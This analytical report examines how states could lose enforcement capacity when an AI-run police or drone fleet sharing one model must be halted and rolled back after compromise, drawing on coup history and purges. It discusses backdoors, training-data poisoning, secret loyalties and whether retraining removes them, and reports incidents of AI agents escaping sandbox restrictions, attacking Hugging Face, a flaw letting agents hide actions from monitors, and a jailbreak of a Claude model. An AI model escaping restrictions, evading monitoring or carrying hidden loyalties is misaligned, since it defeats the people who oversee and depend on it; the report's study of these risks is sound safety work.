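# Enforcement gaps when a police or military fleet running one AI model is rolled back

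## The argument and the background it needs

An enforcement gap is a period in which a state's capacity to enforce its orders falls well below normal because its enforcers are out of service. An enforcer is any person or machine that carries out those orders by force or the threat of force, such as a police officer, a soldier or an armed drone. Human forces have left such gaps when they went on strike or collapsed. Artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause them, because a single AI model could one day run every machine in a police force or an army, and every machine would then share that model's flaws.

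Suppose a state patrols its capital with 4,000 armed drones, all running the same model. Its engineers learn that someone tampered with the model before the last update went out, but they do not know what the change does. The drones may now ignore one gang's trucks, or they may attack the parliament when they receive a signal, or the tampering may have failed and changed nothing important. The interior minister can keep the drones flying, or she can ground them and have no patrols until the engineers install a version they trust. If that takes an hour, few people will notice. A three-week gap in patrols would itself be dangerous if the state had let most of its human officers go years ago.

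With a corrupt human force, the minister would need more time because she would have to find the disloyal officers one by one, but the others would keep working while she looked. No state has a force like the one in the example, so the evidence has to come from partial cases and analogies, some of them loose.

### Why rulers have depended on people

Rulers need other people to enforce their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over the work, describes two ways in which this ties a government to the governed. A government cannot antagonise its police, intelligence services and army too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or let others do so. Enforcers can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations.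 Even dictators depend on enforcers, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could seize power with AI. The report calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

The dependence also puts the ruler, and often the public, at risk. An officer who can refuse an order to shoot can also take a smuggler's money or join a plot. Rulers have responded with pay, privileges, informers and purges, but none of these solves the problem permanently.

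Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI officials would appeal to a state that values control because, if the state succeeds in controlling them, they do not build independent power bases, engage in corruption or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Rivalry between states also encourages automation, since a country that keeps people in its defence may fall behind one that does not. They conclude that automating the security forces would weaken both the threat of overthrow and the habit of refusal.

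Forethought applies this idea to the military and describes several ways it could go wrong. Designers could make military AI openly loyal to a head of state, with no clear instruction about what to do when his orders conflict with the law. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that survives the army's tests. An outsider could hack them. All of this assumes AI much more capable than today's, widely deployed in armed forces, and both works reason from incentives rather than from any case of a ruler who has automated his forces. Still, the condition "if the state succeeds in controlling them" matters a great deal. A ruler who automates relies on the loyalty of the AI instead of the loyalty of thousands of people, and the enforcement-gap argument concerns what happens if the AI proves disloyal. This report calls that event a compromise, meaning a change, made by an enemy or an insider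 or arising in training, that leads enforcers to serve someone or something other than their lawful or intended principal.

### Models, weights, versions and copies

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a long list of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task acceptably. In use, the machine combines an input *x* (a camera image, a radioed order) with the weights *w* by fixed arithmetic to produce an output, *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), which might be a label, a steering command or a decision to fire. A version is one set of weights, and a copy is the same set on another machine. Retraining a model to remove a fault changes its weights and so makes a new version, which engineers must test again.

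Much of the economic appeal of AI systems is that they can be copied. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to build and can't be duplicated, whereas an operator can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and update it far faster than people learn. But copying the weights *w* copies the faults along with the skills. If a certain pattern on the roof of a van makes one drone look away, it will do the same to every drone with those weights, apart from differences in the sensors and any randomness in the system. The drones need not all misbehave at once, since most will never pass over the van. This makes things worse for the engineers, because the good conduct of 3,999 drones is poor evidence that they are sound.

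A little arithmetic shows how this differs from a human force. Take 1,000 officers, each with a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for someone else. If those chances are independent, about ten officers will be disloyal, and a force with more than thirty would be extraordinarily rare. Now give one model the same 1 per cent chance of compromise and install it in 1,000 drones. The expected number of disloyal enforcers is again ten, but behind the average lie a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of all 1,000. (Human disloyalty is not really independent. Officers talk to each other, and regiments have mutinied together, so the contrast is one of degree.)

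A fleet is all the machine enforcers that a state runs under one command, and it is homogeneous if every unit runs the same model. Many problems in a homogeneous fleet still affect only one unit, such as a jammed radio on a drone or altered weights on a captured machine. A compromise can reach the whole fleet only if it enters before the model is copied, in training or in the master file that updates come from, or if an attacker finds a weakness that all the units share and exploits it in many of them. Forethought warns that if one project's AI designs most of an army's systems and reuses software in a hurry, a few shared vulnerabilities may be enough to compromise most of them, and that a sole supplier becomes a single point of failure.

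One of Forethought's remedies is a digital fingerprint, a short code that engineers compute from the weights immediately after training and store in several safe places. Any later change to the weights changes the code. Engineers could use the fingerprint to check whether the 4,000 drones are running the same weights that training produced, but not to detect a fault introduced during training.

### The argument in five premises

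With these terms the argument is short.

1. A compromise reaches every unit in the fleet.
2. The state can send a repair to every unit too.
3. The units must stop work before the repair is ready.
4. Nothing else can do their work in the meantime.
5. Someone will use the gap.

If a repair can reach every unit that the fault reached, machines have an advantage over people. The state can order a rollback, which returns every unit to an earlier version that the state believes is sound. This makes a disloyal force loyal without any arrests. The remaining premises explain how this advantage becomes a hazard. All five premises are open to doubt, and the sections below test each one.

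Whether the units must stop before a replacement is ready depends on the fault. A model that misreads number plates can keep flying under supervision while engineers fix it, but one that may be under a foreign general's control probably cannot. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control, for use if the weapons ever attempt a coup. The switch would be hard-coded so that it works even if the model misbehaves. This would make stopping the units quick and fairly certain, but it would not shorten the wait for a replacement.

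If machines supply a share *m* of normal enforcement capacity, and people or other machines can cover a fraction *c* of what the machines did, then stopping the whole fleet leaves a shortfall of *m*(1 − *c*). A state that relies on machines for 30 per cent of its enforcement, and whose officers can cover half of that, loses 15 per cent, which is unpleasant but survivable. If machines supply 90 per cent and officers can cover only a tenth of that, the state loses 81 per cent. *c* may well fall as *m* rises. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in the economy, firms and workers stop investing in a human skill once they expect the task to be automated. A police academy that expects drones to do the patrolling would presumably shrink too. Forethought speculatively suggests a rule that would counter this effect, under which autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and only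 the human army would deal with a human insurrection. A state that kept to this rule would still have soldiers to call on at home.

Plotters could use the gap to stage a coup. A security force can bring a government down by standing aside, and a grounded fleet can have the same effect even if no one in it chose to stand aside. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a grounded fleet cannot intervene. But plotters need to have their battalions ready on the right day and to know that the outage has begun. An outage that ends before anyone hostile notices it does the state little harm. The premise that someone will use the gap is much stronger if the plotters caused the outage themselves.

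Forethought says that its account of the risk applies under any political system, although it wrote its detailed remedies for democracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the development and use of six police, surveillance and military AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Under every kind of regime, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as gaps in regulation and users who ignore the oversight rules. Six cases, chosen partly because public documents about them exist, cannot show how common these features are, but they do show that democracies also build systems with them.

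A democracy may lose less in a week without enforcers than a regime that much of its population hates. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most of what a democratic state does, including collecting taxes, rests on widespread voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. The subjects of a hated regime might welcome such a week. The argument predicts danger to whoever holds power, whether or not they deserve to keep it.

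### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Police mostly use AI to handle words, images and schedules. Police1's white paper *Artificial intelligence has arrived* draws on a 2026 survey of 758 readers of the law-enforcement trade site. Of these, 40 per cent said their agency was experimenting with AI, and 23 per cent said it had built AI into its workflows. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) covers an invitation-only meeting of 13 agencies, mostly from the American West Coast, that Microsoft co-hosted. It reports that 83 per cent of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and that they were most interested in using AI for report writing, crime analysis and staffing. Neither group is a representative sample, and the figures don't measure the use of machines to carry out enforcement.

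Britain looks similar. Its police use live facial recognition, and AI sorts non-emergency calls and transcribes notes, according to UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026), the announcement of a committee investigation in November. Physical robots are rarer. In Khaleej Times' *AI powers the next generation of policing and public safety* (2026), an executive at the consultancy Deloitte calls the technology early-stage. He mentions robots that inspect or move suspicious packages and search vehicles, warehouses and tunnels, and says officers should still make the final decisions.

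Armies have gone further, and in their systems it matters who decides to use force. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system. A person controls a remotely piloted drone throughout. An AI-assisted system may find and track a target but leaves the decision to fire to an operator. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Most combat systems still leave the decision to open fire with a commander or operator, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* ("A year until war without people?"). *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, in the Russian magazine Expert, describes the American targeting platform Maven as working this way. The software marks likely targets on a digital map, and an operator decides whether to strike.

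There have been fatal exceptions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI picked the targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing The New York Times, reports that investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that operators had steered the drone to the station and its software had then apparently selected the propane tanks as the target.

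Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month for robot warfare* (2026) reports defence ministry figures showing that Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, which gives them a reason to log everything. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, though human troops remain essential for many tasks. If the corps succeeds and the machines provide a third of its capacity, losing all of them would reduce that capacity by at most a third. A fault in one model should reduce it much less, because Ukraine fields many types of robot.

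The rules that keep people involved in decisions to use force are under pressure. Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns in ČT24's *Nedopusťme, aby stroje rozhodovaly o zabíjení lidí, zní z OSN* that military AI has moved from analysis and target identification into drone operations, at the expense of human judgement. Lethal autonomous weapons still had no proper legal framework when governments prepared to meet in Geneva in November, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Weeks earlier, American and Russian diplomats had a clause on human control over lethal AI removed from a UN draft, according to a Washington Post report cited by RBC-Ukraine.

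The argument also depends on uniformity, which is starting to develop in back-office work. The British government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally, for economies of scale and faster deployment, according to UK Parliament. PoliceAI, a national centre that opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, is testing tools for sorting and summarising digital evidence in up to ten forces and plans to extend them to all 43 forces in England and Wales by 2027, according to the National Policing Institute. The centre projects a saving equal to the work of 3,000 officers a year. If every force came to depend on the same tool and a fault made it unavailable for a week, detectives would fall behind on their case files, but patrols would continue as usual.

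## How a fleet-wide rollback works and where the time goes

A state that suspects its fleet must detect the fault, decide what to do, halt the units, find a sound earlier version or retrain the model, test the result, recertify it, distribute it and put the units back to work. Only part of this time belongs to the enforcement gap. Before the halt the fleet is still patrolling, though perhaps for the wrong master, and each day of delay adds to the state's exposure. Exposure is the number of force-days that compromised enforcers serve before the state removes or repairs them, a force-day being one day of the whole force's work. The gap starts when the units stop. If they all stay offline until the end, its length is

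*G* = *F* + *T* + *C* + *D* + *R*,

where *F* is the time it takes to find or make a sound version, *T* the time for testing, *C* for recertifying, *D* for distributing and *R* for getting units back to their posts. Work that the engineers finished before the fault appeared drops out of the sum, which is the attraction of a standby model, a second model already tested and installed.

| Step | What it needs | What can delay it | Are units offline? |
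|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring, audits or a tip-off | A fault that shows only in rare conditions | No |
| Decide | A person with authority and a rule for doubtful alarms | Doubt, or reluctance to lose the patrols | No |
| Halt | A stop order that works even if the model misbehaves | Units out of contact | They go offline one after another |
| Find or retrain | Stored versions and records of their training | Not knowing when the fault began | Yes, if the fault makes them dangerous |
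| Test | Simulators, test ranges and a few spare units | An unknown trigger | As above |
| Recertify | An authority that can approve the repair | Disputes over what counts as safe | As above |
| Distribute | A channel the state still trusts | Remote units, loading by hand | Each unit, at least while it installs |
| Resume | Checks on the returning units | New faults that the checks turn up | Fewer each day |

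### Three faults that need different repairs

Suppose the drones over the capital start to ignore certain trucks. The cause could be a bad update that the engineers trained carelessly, with no intent to harm the state. Last month's version still works, has passed its tests and has a record of service, so the engineers can restore it and skip most of the search and much of the testing. Tampering with the master file after training is nearly as easy to undo, because the stored fingerprint will no longer match the file and the engineers can go back to the original. The repair may still be slow if the update leaves units unable to receive another one, as happened to many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed in 2024.

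A compromise introduced in training is worse, because the state may have no sound version to restore. If someone poisoned the training data eighteen months ago, every version since then may contain the fault, and each will still match its fingerprint. Rolling back to last month's version could replace one compromised version with another. The engineers would have to go back much further, retrain the model, or start again from data they trust.

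If an enemy has stolen the command channel, rolling back the model won't help, because the model isn't faulty. The drones ignore the trucks because someone with valid codes told them to, and any earlier version would obey the same order. The state needs new codes, and it has to get them to the drones by a route the enemy doesn't control, which may mean sending a technician with a cable. It also can't rely on the stolen channel to send its halt order and replacement model, as it normally would.

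On the first day, the engineers may not know what went wrong. A change in the model's fingerprint points to tampering after training, but an unchanged fingerprint is consistent with a bad update, a training compromise or stolen codes. The log of orders might show which of these happened, unless a thief could have edited it. A cautious minister will probably ground the fleet before knowing whether a rollback can help, so part of the enforcement gap will be spent diagnosing the fault.

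### Detecting the fault and stopping the fleet

Detection time depends heavily on the attacker's goal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret changes, separates sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Routine performance checks catch sabotage fairly easily. Subversion can take the form of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a phrase or an image. The report's military example is an autonomous weapon that avoids targets displaying a particular visual marker. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, so the behaviour stays dormant in the developer's tests.

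Banerjee and Aarne also describe secret loyalties, in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, though models may gain them soon.

Their report opens with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of an American coding model, and the developer finds out nine months after release. A police fleet running on a compromised model for that long would have about 270 force-days of exposure. The nine-month figure is hypothetical, but a backdoor that rarely activates could plausibly go undetected that long.

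Someone then has to decide whether an alarm justifies a gap in enforcement. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for handling incidents with AI models already in use, recommended that developers set specific thresholds for action in advance. It also warned that developers have reputational, financial and legal reasons to avoid stopping a model. A minister who promised the public that the drones were safe has similar reasons.

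Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff must immediately pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is workable for OpenAI because pausing a training run leaves no streets unguarded. A police force with the same rule would lose patrols whenever its staff took longer than 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false. It might keep some patrols by pausing only a few drones, but that would help little if the suspected fault were in the model they all share.

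People can hesitate even when there is a rule. In September, one of OpenAI's research models got around the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and about two and a half hours passed before staff shut it down by hand.

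OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. NDTV explains that the software running the model needs permission from Control Room to generate anything, so the stop does not depend on the model's cooperation. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every output.

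A drone fleet could use the same design, but drones lose contact far more often than computers in a data centre. Suppose each permission lasts *L* hours. A drone that is jammed or out of range keeps flying for up to *L* hours after the state orders a halt. It also stops after *L* hours without contact, even if there is no fault. A short *L* lets the state halt the fleet quickly, but it also lets anyone with a good jammer ground it. If *L* is twelve hours and 5 per cent of the capital's 4,000 drones are out of contact, 200 drones could keep serving the wrong side for half a day.

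Some units may never receive the order. *Deployment Corrections* points out that a developer can correct a model only while it keeps control of it. A captured drone keeps its old weights, and the enemy can study them for weaknesses that the rest of the fleet still shares. Stopping the units that do respond also takes care, because a drone needs somewhere to land and someone has to collect an armed robot that stops in a crowd.

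### Choosing a version to go back to

Going back to an older version also undoes every repair made since. If engineers retrained the model in May so that it no longer mistakes a painted tarpaulin for empty road, the April version will make that mistake again. Smugglers who used the trick in April will probably remember it, and an enemy might even provoke a rollback to restore the old weakness. Manufacturers of some devices block the installation of old software for this reason. A state that buys such devices needs a way to override the block and must prevent unauthorized people from using it. Engineers can work around known weaknesses, for instance by sending officers to the roads where the tarpaulin trick works, but only if they have kept a good list of what they fixed and officers are available.

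After a training compromise they also have to work out when the fault got in, which is hard because an attacker may need to add very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they added the poison during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

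These models are small by the standards of 2026, and a model that steers drones by camera might need a different amount of poisoned data. But if the result carries over even roughly, engineers could be looking for a few hundred items in a collection too large for anyone to read. They can't tell which stored versions are clean until they know when those items were added. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. With such records, the engineers could pick the last version trained before the suspicious data arrived. Without them, they must either go back to a much older version, which is probably clean but will certainly perform poorly, or try to remove the fault with more training.

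### Whether retraining removes a hidden behaviour

Retraining keeps the recent improvements, but experiments since 2024 show that it can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with the standard safety methods. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and trained the models on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, a method called adversarial training.

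Later papers differ in how strongly they state the result. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that none of the methods succeeded, and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says that certain behaviours can persist through these methods, and that adversarial training may teach models to recognise their triggers better. The second, more careful wording is the right one for a fleet, because a ministry can learn from an experiment with deliberately planted backdoors that retraining sometimes fails, but not how often.

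*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also reports its own broad study of what further fine-tuning does to backdoors in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Fine-tuning sometimes erased the backdoor, but in other cases the backdoor survived in part, survived whole, or changed route, which the paper calls rerouting. None of these backdoors was designed to withstand retraining, and a capable intelligence service would presumably try to build one that was. Because the outcomes vary, engineers who retrain a fleet's model cannot know beforehand which one they will get, and if they don't know the trigger, they will struggle to tell afterwards.

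Knowing a backdoor's trigger helps engineers a great deal in removing it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor in a language model can correspond to a single direction in the model's internal calculations, so engineers can try to remove it without retraining. The basic edit replaces a matrix of weights *W* with *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*, where *d* is a vector of length one along that direction. The edited layer can no longer produce output along *d*.

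The backdoor's direction overlapped with the ones the models use to refuse harmful requests, so removing it directly made the models less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, edits the layers one at a time and preserves the part that governs refusal. Across two model families and six kinds of attack, the backdoors worked less often after NEEDLE than after any rival method. NEEDLE completely removed the backdoor that made models insert malicious code.

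The paper recommends this kind of targeted edit when information about the trigger is available. The repair could therefore be fairly quick if the police seize a truck with the pattern still on its roof. If they have only an informer's claim that the model is disloyal, the engineers have to use broad retraining, with its uncertain results.

### Testing, recertifying and distributing the repair

Engineers can calculate how much testing ordinary faults require. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it fails on fewer than one patrol in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean patrols in simulation. They already have much of this evidence for a version that served for months before the bad update, but they have to collect it again for a retrained version.

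The arithmetic does not apply to a backdoor, because its trigger does not appear at random. If the trigger is one of a million possible roof patterns and the engineers test 30,000 of them, they have a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

Auditors also have more sophisticated ways to search for hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours, some subtle and some overt. The researchers trained the models not to confess, and built an AI investigator that could use various tools to find the behaviours. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts for the model being audited. Success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations,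 and better adversarial training made auditing harder still.

So a week of auditing that finds nothing could be strong or weak evidence, depending on methods that only the attacker knows. Unlike the benchmark's designers, the minister's auditors would not know whether there was anything to find. Nobody has a good rule for when they should stop looking.

Recertification is the formal permission to put the repaired version into service. It depends more on institutions than on computing, and for military equipment it can take longer than the repair. It takes longest when the certifying authority has no agreed standard for the fault and has to develop one while the fleet is grounded.

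Distribution is quick if the state has planned for it. Loading a 20-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds per drone. A depot that loads 4,000 drones one at a time needs over seven days, but with a hundred loading bays working at once it needs less than two hours. A drone that still has the earlier version in its memory needs only the order to switch. Units at remote posts may have to wait for a truck or a technician, and if the state suspects a compromise, it should not let them operate on the withdrawn version while they wait. The shortfall shrinks gradually during this stage because repaired drones can fly while the others wait.

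### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an AI model in wide public use went out of service for all its users at once. The American developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

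The government heard of this, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order, which the company received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The department required a licence before any foreign national could access them, including foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. One customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order overturned.

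Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not tell it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A ministry that cannot tell which of its drones are affected would likewise have to suspend its whole fleet.

The halt took a few hours. Willison's blog post about the order, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), includes the log of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The calls began to fail at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, with an error message directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the company's statement of the same title (2026).

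Most users could therefore fall back on a worse model, but switching was not always simple. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's briefing, advised companies to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry regulations required a further review before they switched. A police force whose rules require approval for each model could have a working substitute and still not be allowed to use it.

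Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious, saying that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and models from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Anthropic still addressed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's output and blocks anything that looks dangerous. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable 5 performed worse after it returned.

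Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a new evaluation by its export-control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July and to the big cloud services soon after.

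The public was without Fable 5 for more than eighteen days, of which the halt itself took less than five hours. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rest went to building the classifier, testing it and negotiating. Its engineers could not have ended the outage by themselves, however quickly they worked, because that required the department's consent. The department, an outside authority, therefore controlled the recertification step of the rollback, and it had no established standard to apply.

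The case is a loose analogy in other respects. A government ordered the halt because of what users might do with the model, and nobody had compromised the model. The repair Anthropic describes was an added filter, not a rollback. A state might use a filter on its own fleet if the fault had a recognisable sign, such as drones turning away from trucks with a certain roof pattern, and this could be much faster than retraining. A filter would not help against a hidden loyalty whose trigger nobody knew, because the engineers would not know what to block.

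### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models on its own initiative. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause followed the incident with the outside chatbot and covered training, evaluation and any inference (running a trained model) that involved tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) instead connects the pause to the company's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. OpenAI's later accounts point to the chatbot incident.

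This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. In July its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It says that meeting the security standards it then set itself caused great cost and delay to its research. When it paused again in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also said it expected to have to pause again.

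The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

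These repairs changed the systems around the models and did not roll back the models themselves. Similarly, a state with a stolen command channel would have to replace its codes and leave the model alone. The search also turned up faults beyond the one that had prompted the pause. The same could easily happen to a grounded fleet, because engineers tend to find new faults when they first examine a system closely. A minister who is told that the repair will take three days should ask whether that estimate allows time to fix faults that have not yet been found.

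OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, which may partly explain why it needed eleven days and Anthropic more than eighteen. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A ministry that approved its own repairs could likewise have its drones flying sooner, but with a greater risk that they were still compromised.

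## Replacing officers gradually and repairing machines at once, compared in numbers

A state can't restore its human officers to an earlier version, so if it learns that smugglers or plotters have recruited some of them, it has to investigate, dismiss those it believes guilty, move others to less sensitive posts, and hire and train replacements. Most of the force keeps working meanwhile, including the traitors investigators haven't yet found.

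### How a state repairs an infiltrated force

Investigators rarely have a good test of loyalty, and even a fairly accurate one works badly when there are few traitors. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) describes a hypothetical agency that uses lie detectors to screen 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 80 per cent of the spies, eight fail and two pass. About 1,600 employees fail in total, so someone who fails has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. According to the full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the agency may then have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or assign scarce investigators to find the few real threats among those who failed.

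Failing the test is stronger evidence of disloyalty when infiltration is heavy. If a fifth of the 10,000 were disloyal and the test's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 1,600 traitors and fail about 1,280 loyal people. More than half of those who failed would then be traitors, but 400 traitors would still pass.

A state that rotates its officers doesn't have to decide who is guilty. A commander who changes post every two years has less time to build a personal following or get to know the local smugglers. (The political scientists Baturo and Olar warn that research can confuse such reshuffles with purges, though the two are distinct strategies.) However, rotation doesn't remove a traitor, and *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) argues that frequent moves and dismissals keep officers from forming the close relationships with their troops that they need to coordinate in battle.

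Dismissals also remove skill. Since 2022, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission, including Zhang Youxia, one of the few Chinese commanders with substantial battle experience. Sudduth expects that developing younger officers as replacements will take several years. Saddam Hussein reversed a similar policy during his war with Iran, once he realised that he could lose power if Iraq lost. He began promoting officers on merit, and the Iraqi army's performance improved quickly in 1987 and 1988.

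A ruler may also have to wait before he can purge safely. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016), a ruler chooses how hard to purge his senior officers, and they see it coming. They can launch a coup at once, which succeeds with probability *p*₁, or they can wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect and a later coup succeeds with probability *p*₂/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the intensity of the purge and *p*₂ is the chance they would have had without it. They put up with the purge only if waiting leaves them at least as strong as they are now, so the hardest purge the ruler can get away with is

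*e* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

If the officers' chance is 10 per cent today and would otherwise recover to 30 per cent, the ruler can set *e* at 2 and hold it at 10 per cent. If the officers are already at their strongest, any purge provokes a coup. Sudduth tested the theory using data on military purges under 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The results supported the prediction that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, for example just after taking power in a coup themselves.

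In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, but officers refused to obey the successor. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. A democracy removing bribed constables has much less to fear, since constables seldom stage coups. But when disloyalty among generals is most dangerous, a ruler who discovers it may have to leave them in command for months, which prolongs the risk of a coup.

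Making a purge more violent does not make up for poor information about subordinates. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models purges as a way to motivate and screen large numbers of subordinates. In the model, a more violent purge always makes people work harder, but it improves the selection of who stays only if violence is already low. In a violent purge, even a record of good performance does not guarantee an officer's safety.

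### Turkey's air force after the coup attempt of 2016

Turkey shows how long the skill can take to replace. On 15 July 2016, part of its armed forces tried to seize power, and pilots bombed the parliament. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whose movement denies involvement. The Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems* reports that only about two dozen F-16 pilots took part, in eleven aircraft, but the air force purged more than 300 in the following days.

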